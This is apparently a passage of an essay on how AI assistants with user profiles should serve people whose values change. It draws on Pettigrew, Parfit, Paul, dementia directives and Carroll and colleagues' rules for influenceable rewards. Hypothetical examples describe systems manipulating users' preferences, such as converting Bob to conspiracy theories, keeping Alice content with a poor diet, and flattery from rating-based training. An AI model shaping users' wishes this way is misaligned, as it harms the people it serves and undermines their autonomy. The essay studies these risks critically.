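None of these studies measured s or m for people who use an assistant for months. The experiments by Yang and by Li, Song and colleagues each took a single session, and the Google DeepMind trial lasted five days. Longer chat records wouldn't settle the question, because someone who still sounds like their old profile may simply not have changed.

A direct test would randomly assign long-term users to a frozen profile, an updated profile or no profile. Researchers would then measure the users' traits without the assistant, for example with questionnaires and ratings by friends. They would need to check whether people who had moved away from their profile moved back. Comparing the groups' average scores wouldn't work, because a frozen profile would raise some people's scores and lower others'.

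If m = .005, a frozen profile would pull a user who is one SD away from it back by about 0.23 SD in a year. A trial would need roughly 300 such users in each group to detect that effect. Few adults change by a full SD within a couple of years, so the trial would have to enroll thousands of users to find enough of them. An AI company could run this trial, but users with a frozen profile or no profile might get worse answers for a year.

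### Remedies and what they cost

An expiry date limits how long an assistant relies on a note that nobody has checked. The assistant should check by asking the user, since recent behaviour may reflect the note itself. But questions interrupt people. In one version of Yang's experiment, the assistant asked whether people wanted to hear its view before it wrote the letter. Only 61% went on to send a letter, compared with 88% when it did as they asked. Some of the drop may be due to the advice itself, which 37 of the 61 people chose to hear.

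Visible profiles let users spot what has changed. *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025) tested a tool that showed 14 people how the interests inferred from their YouTube history had developed over the years. Nine found the results accurate, and some noticed changes in what they watched and how they used the site. One participant thought they might cut down on "junk".

Seeing a profile can also change how people describe themselves. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had a language model rate 20 employees' communication styles from their workplace data. The employees rated themselves on the same scale, then compared the two sets of ratings and read the evidence for the model's. This helped them find mistakes in the profile, but also led some to revise their self-ratings. The evidence may have reminded them of something they had overlooked, or they may have been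 swayed by the model's ratings. The model also tended to rate people too highly on socially desirable traits, and few people would be eager to correct that mistake.

If users could see their profiles, they could correct them sooner, which would improve the service and the evidence. But seeing a profile could also change how users see themselves. In the advertising experiments, people changed their self-image only when they believed that the advertisement reflected their own behaviour, and a visible profile makes that connection obvious.

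Dated observations are probably safer than labels. Ruth can decide whether "chose group outings in 2024" is still true, while "outgoing" sounds like a judgement of who she is. It would also help to explain where an entry came from, as Brown recommends for recommender systems. If Farah had known that the posts reflected her neighbourhood, she would have had no reason to worry about her own behaviour. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) goes further and proposes organizing an assistant's memory around goals that users can see and revise. This would let Ruth say who she wants to become, but the paper offers it as a proposition to test.

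Another remedy is to answer some questions without the profile. This gives the assistant evidence that the profile hasn't shaped and reduces any influence the profile has on the user. If the assistant ignored the profile in a fifth of its answers, and this cut both s and m by a fifth, the share undone in the main example would fall from 28% to 20%. Ignoring it in half of the answers would lower the share to 11%. Those answers will fit the user less well, so a developer could limit this to low-stakes matters such as leisure suggestions, and always take facts such as allergies into account.

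Deliberately varying the suggestions is less drastic. When Ruth asks about her day off, the assistant could suggest the quiz night, a film at home and a solitary walk. Her choice would then be much better evidence of what she likes. But variety isn't neutral either, because someone has to decide which alternatives to include.

Carroll and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to stop their recommender from manipulating users. They rewarded it for choices that suited users' initial preferences, but warned that this reward alone would encourage the system to keep preferences static. So they also rewarded choices that suited the preferences users would have developed if shown random items. The new recommender shifted preferences much less, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. A company that earns money from engagement would have little reason to accept this loss.

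Forgetting too much also causes problems. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. An assistant that had forgotten the earlier instruction would have failed this user. Whether it is wrong to hold someone to an earlier choice depends partly on what they wanted when they made it.

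Users also come to rely on being understood. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people spent 14 days using an emotional-support app that was personalized partly through its memory of earlier sessions. Their opening messages became about 3% shorter each day, while their average helpfulness rating rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Memory may not be the main reason the messages got shorter, because users had also partly learned how the app responded. But an app that forgot everything would presumably make people explain themselves again. Shorter messages also give the app less evidence that anything has changed, so it has to rely more on what it already stores.

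An assistant can influence its users even without a profile of them. In the experiment by Li, Song and colleagues, GPT-4o had no information about the participants when they started chatting, yet their self-ratings moved towards the model's and became more alike. If Ruth's assistant deleted all its information about her, it might draw her towards the model's default personality instead of the person she was in 2024.

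## Which self an assistant should serve when values have changed

Even an assistant that noticed every change in a user would have to decide whether to follow her current wishes or her earlier ones. No simple rule gives a good answer every time. Following the latest preference fails people who asked in advance for help resisting a temptation, but the assistant can't always follow older preferences either, because some people have really changed.

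*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. Two more invented users, Tom and Ingrid, also want to change earlier instructions. Tom overspends when he is tired, so one evening he asks his assistant to resist any purchase over £100 after 11 p.m. At 1 a.m. he wants a £900 guitar and tells it to drop the rule. Ingrid was a devout Catholic in 2024 and had her assistant keep Sundays free for Mass. Her faith has since faded, she hasn't been to church for a year, and she now wants to take a pottery course on Sunday mornings.

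Following the latest preference works well for Ingrid but badly for Tom, whose latest preference is the one he asked the assistant to resist. Under this rule, such requests could never have any effect. Whether the rule works for Alice depends on why she changed her mind. She may have recovered, she may have decided that the diet wasn't worth it, or she may just be hungry after a long day. The opposite rule, holding people to their earlier instructions, would help Tom but would keep reserving Ingrid's Sundays for a church she has left.

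### Whether past values keep any authority

The case for counting only present values is that we should choose by what we care about, and nobody still cares about a goal they have abandoned. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. But Derek Parfit recalled in a 1984 book that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, and that he didn't want this only on condition that the wish lasted. If the wish was unconditional in this way, it may still count after he lost it.

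Tom seems to be a counterexample to the present-values view, but its defenders can reply that his values haven't changed. Pettigrew makes this point about Bill, a lifelong atheist who took pride in facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his old values, but fear keeps him from acting on them. By contrast, Brenda, also an atheist, converts after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. She is fatally injured on the way home and asks for a priest because of her new values.

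If Tom is like Bill, an assistant that resists the guitar is serving his present values. But Bill and Brenda make the same request, so the assistant has to judge how the wish arose and whether it reflects a passing state or a lasting change. This also lets a stubborn assistant dismiss any unwelcome change as temptation. Many economists instead treat temptation as a brief switch in preferences. Tom then has two sets of preferences, and someone has to decide which "self" has authority. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) raise this question about such economic models in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*.

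Pettigrew argues that past values can matter even when a person's values have really changed. In one example, Roshni's grandmother gave up her own interests to educate Roshni and hoped she would go to university. Few people would object if Roshni gave that hope some weight after her grandmother's death. In another, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, and worked hard at school so that she could support herself. She then lost interest in music, and her schoolwork earned her a place to study physics. Pettigrew thinks Blandine owes her past selves some consideration because she benefits from their sacrifices.

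The two cases differ because the grandmother never gave up her hope, whereas Blandine abandoned music. Pettigrew replies that a person is like a group of successive selves, each of which kept its values while it existed. Readers who think of Blandine as one person who changed her mind will probably find this unconvincing. Even if they accept it, giving past values some weight doesn't require obeying them, and Pettigrew accepts that other people may have no right to enforce such obligations. Ingrid may owe something to the woman who gave up her Sundays for years, but that doesn't mean her assistant may hold her to it.

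Tom did give his assistant permission to hold him to his word, so his request is more like a promise. Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit thought this might not be possible if the person who received it had changed too much. In one of his examples, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals arranges to give away the land he will inherit, and makes his wife promise to hold him to it whatever he says later.

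This idea has awkward results for assistants. Tom at 1 a.m. is almost the same person as Tom at 8 p.m., so he could release the assistant from its promise. But if Ingrid had made it promise in 2024 to keep her in the church, she might now have changed too much to release it. Promises would then have the most force over people who have changed the most. A better reason to honour Tom's request is that he foresaw what he would want at 1 a.m. and can still cancel the rule in the morning.

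### Giving every self a weight

Pettigrew's own proposal is to count all of a person's selves and average their values:

value of an option = Σ p(s) × (w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂ + …)

Here, s is one way things could turn out, and p(s) is how likely the person now thinks s is. Each U is how much one self would value the option in that case, and each w is that self's weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

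Suppose Ingrid can either stay in the church choir or take the pottery course, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that her faith will return. The values in the table are invented and range from 0 to 10.

| | Past Ingrid | Present Ingrid | Future Ingrid, if faith returns | Future Ingrid, if not | Future average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choir | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Pottery | 2 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 7.2 |

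With weights of .2 for the past, .5 for the present and .3 for the future, the choir scores 4.3 and pottery 6.1. With weights of .6, .3 and .1, the choir scores 6.6 and pottery 4.0. If the present and future weights stay in the ratio 5 to 3, the choir scores higher once the weight for the past exceeds about .36.

The main objection is that nothing determines how much weight each self should get. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves that share more of our current memories and values, an idea from Parfit, but doesn't claim that rationality requires it. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests this suggestion on Fernando, who can make a binding choice now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He expects to want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets once he retires. On Pettigrew's suggestion, he should commit to charity.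 But by the same reasoning, Fernanda, who wants portraits now and expects to prefer charity later, should commit to the portraits. We could add a rule that morally better values count for more, but the theory is compatible with almost any such rule, so it gives little guidance by itself.

A person can accept that freedom because she chooses her own weights. For an assistant with millions of users, the developer would choose them. Letting each user set the weights would take that choice away from the developer, but present values would still decide, because the present user would be setting them.

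The method also needs a common scale, so that a 9 from Ingrid in 2024 means as much as a 9 today. Its answer can depend on how finely we describe the options. In Pettigrew's example, a man considering adoption gives parenthood a value of 2 at every stage and childlessness 1, so he should adopt. If the description also covers whether the child turns out introverted or extroverted, which his later selves care about a lot, the value of adopting falls to 0. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe everything that any of the selves would care about, which a profile made of short notes can't do.

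Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, argues that a person choosing between two lives should compare how they would feel about each one while living it. He considers someone who will wish they were single if they marry, and wish they were married if they don't. Suppose they would rate marriage 4 out of 10 when married and single life 5 when single. On this view they should stay single, even if they would rate marriage 8 while single, because they wouldn't be living the married life when they gave that rating. This approach avoids weighing every self against every other, but it requires a forecast of how the person would feel about each life.

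### Predicting a self that doesn't exist yet

In the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that for some choices we can't make such a forecast. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) sets out the standard theory, in which a person multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value to them and adds up the results. Paul objects that people who have never had a child don't know what having one would be like for them, so they have no value to put into the sum. Having the child may also change what they care about.

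Pettigrew responds by treating the missing value as one more uncertainty. If we know how other people felt after becoming parents, we can assign a probability to each way we might feel. Paul worries that this is inauthentic, because someone who chooses by statistics about strangers is no longer choosing from her own point of view.

An assistant makes both sides of this dispute more pressing. It could have records of thousands of new parents who resemble Ruth, so its forecast might be much better than hers. Suppose it predicts an 80% chance that she would be glad to have a child if she had one, and an 80% chance that she would be glad to be childless if she didn't. Both forecasts could be accurate, because whichever life she lived would help shape the values she judged it by. More data would improve the forecasts but wouldn't settle which of these people she should become.

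Expecting to be glad of a choice afterwards isn't always a good reason to make it. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around 40. The risk disappears if she waits three months. She clearly has good reason to wait, even though if she conceives now she will love that child and wouldn't swap them for another. An assistant that ranked her options by how much it predicted she would later approve of them could give her the wrong advice even if its predictions were perfect.

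In the panel studies, major life events had little consistent effect on traits or political views, which is some reason to think that complete transformations are rare. But the questionnaires didn't measure attachment to one's own child, the change that matters most in Paul's example. For most everyday choices, such as whether to take a pottery course, a user can try it and see.

### Advance directives in dementia

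Doctors and lawyers already face a version of this problem when someone with dementia has left written instructions about medical care. The best-known case is Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. In 1993, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that she had earlier signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, ask whether doctors should withhold antibiotics if Margo catches an easily treatable pneumonia.

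Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the view she formed earlier still applies. The argument requires that she is still the same person, because otherwise the directive would be one person's instruction to let another die. Dworkin's *Autonomy and the Demented Self* acknowledges that many theories of identity deny this, but holds that identity survives dementia.

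The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. One of her reasons resembles Paul's: when Margo signed, she didn't know what her life with dementia would be like. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people routinely make binding decisions without knowing the outcome. That is a fair answer to the point about ignorance, but Margo, unlike most people who decide badly, can't reconsider. Dresser also makes the moral argument that the patient has interests now. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that we have duties to protect people living with disabilities.

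Even if Dworkin is right, his argument doesn't support letting an assistant overrule a competent user. Margo's earlier wishes have authority because she can no longer replace them, but Alice, Tom and Ingrid can still replace theirs.

Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Earlier reviews had found these wishes stable, but most of the studies they covered assessed patients twice within a short period.

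The number of assessments matters because the review counted any change at all. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra assessment. Noise alone could produce a rise like this. Suppose nobody's wishes change, but patients give the "wrong" one of two answers 10% of the time. After two assessments, 18% will have given inconsistent answers, and after seven, 52%. Some changes were probably real, since they were associated with recent hospital stays, emotional distress or a misunderstanding of the prognosis. But we can't tell from the review how many patients had lastingly changed their minds.

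Some goals may be more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and found that 61% were consistent about whether extending life was important to them, compared with 86% for being comfortable. Part of that gap arises because nearly everyone rates comfort as important. If people's answers on the three occasions had been unrelated, about 65% would still have looked consistent about comfort, compared with about 29% for extending life. Most of the participants could still answer for themselves, so the results help show how soon a directive needs reviewing, not whether Margo's earlier wishes should outrank her present happiness.

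### Eight rules for a system that can change its user

Doctors who follow a directive don't usually cause the change in the patient's wishes. An assistant might change its user's wishes, as the simulated recommenders did, and this makes it harder to choose a rule. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of Alice's story, developers have trained her assistant to maximize her later satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

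The usual mathematical model of an AI system's choices has a set of situations, the actions available, the probabilities of what happens next, and one fixed function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues replace this function with a family of functions, one for each state of mind the user could be in. The system's actions can then change both the situation and the user's state of mind. If no course of action is best according to every state of mind, we have to choose which scores to use, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so.

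| Whose wishes count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It can pay to create wishes that are easy to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | Earlier objections to being influenced count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | Can lock in old wishes and make later selves unhappy |
| Those the user would have had without the system | No credit for helping her improve on them, and harmful influence is still possible |
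| The user's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| The user's now, looking only one step ahead | Rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One set that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the user away from it |
| Those of every possible self, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

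In an example of the first row, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him one, he becomes a believer and wants more. He scores the first one −100 and each later one +100. His running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. If only his final wishes count, even a system that plans one step ahead will convert him.

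Counting only Bob's initial wishes would protect him if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what he wants, it will keep feeding them to him and try to draw him back if he loses interest. The system would then be locking him in by design, rather than because its notes are out of date. Asking him again periodically may not help, because by then he may sincerely want to stay as he is.

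Serving a person's initial wishes can even turn them into someone who no longer holds those wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a poet. In their version, Derek longs to write poetry but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, although he would then score every further step −10.

Two of the rules avoid this kind of harm by limiting what the system may do. One forbids it to change how the user's wishes would have developed, which leaves only inaction in most of the examples. The other allows influence if every self the user could become would do at least as well as without the system. This rule would permit teaching someone to read if all of those selves were glad of it. But a single objecting self can block an action, so in Bob's case the system can again do nothing.

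These examples prove that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the system knows exactly what the user would want in every state of mind. This makes the result stronger, since better measurement wouldn't remove the conflict. But existing systems resemble some of the riskier rules. Recommenders that maximize engagement over time come close to counting the user's wishes at each moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is more like counting their final wishes, which may help explain why chatbots flatter.

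The model also can't directly express Tom's request. For each state of mind, it scores actions and their results, but not changes from one state of mind to another. "Don't listen to me when I'm tired" is a wish about which of his wishes to follow. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such wishes to the model. This would help with Tom, but Bob the believer could also ask the system to ignore any later doubts.

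Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends who change without having a theory of how to do it. A friend would just free up Ingrid's Sundays. A friend might ask Alice once whether the doctor's advice had changed, and then let her order. Tom's assistant could leave the guitar in the basket until morning, as he asked, and tell him how to cancel the rule. But it would be wrong to delay a £300 train ticket he needed at 1 a.m. to reach a sick parent, since that isn't the kind of spending he was worried about.
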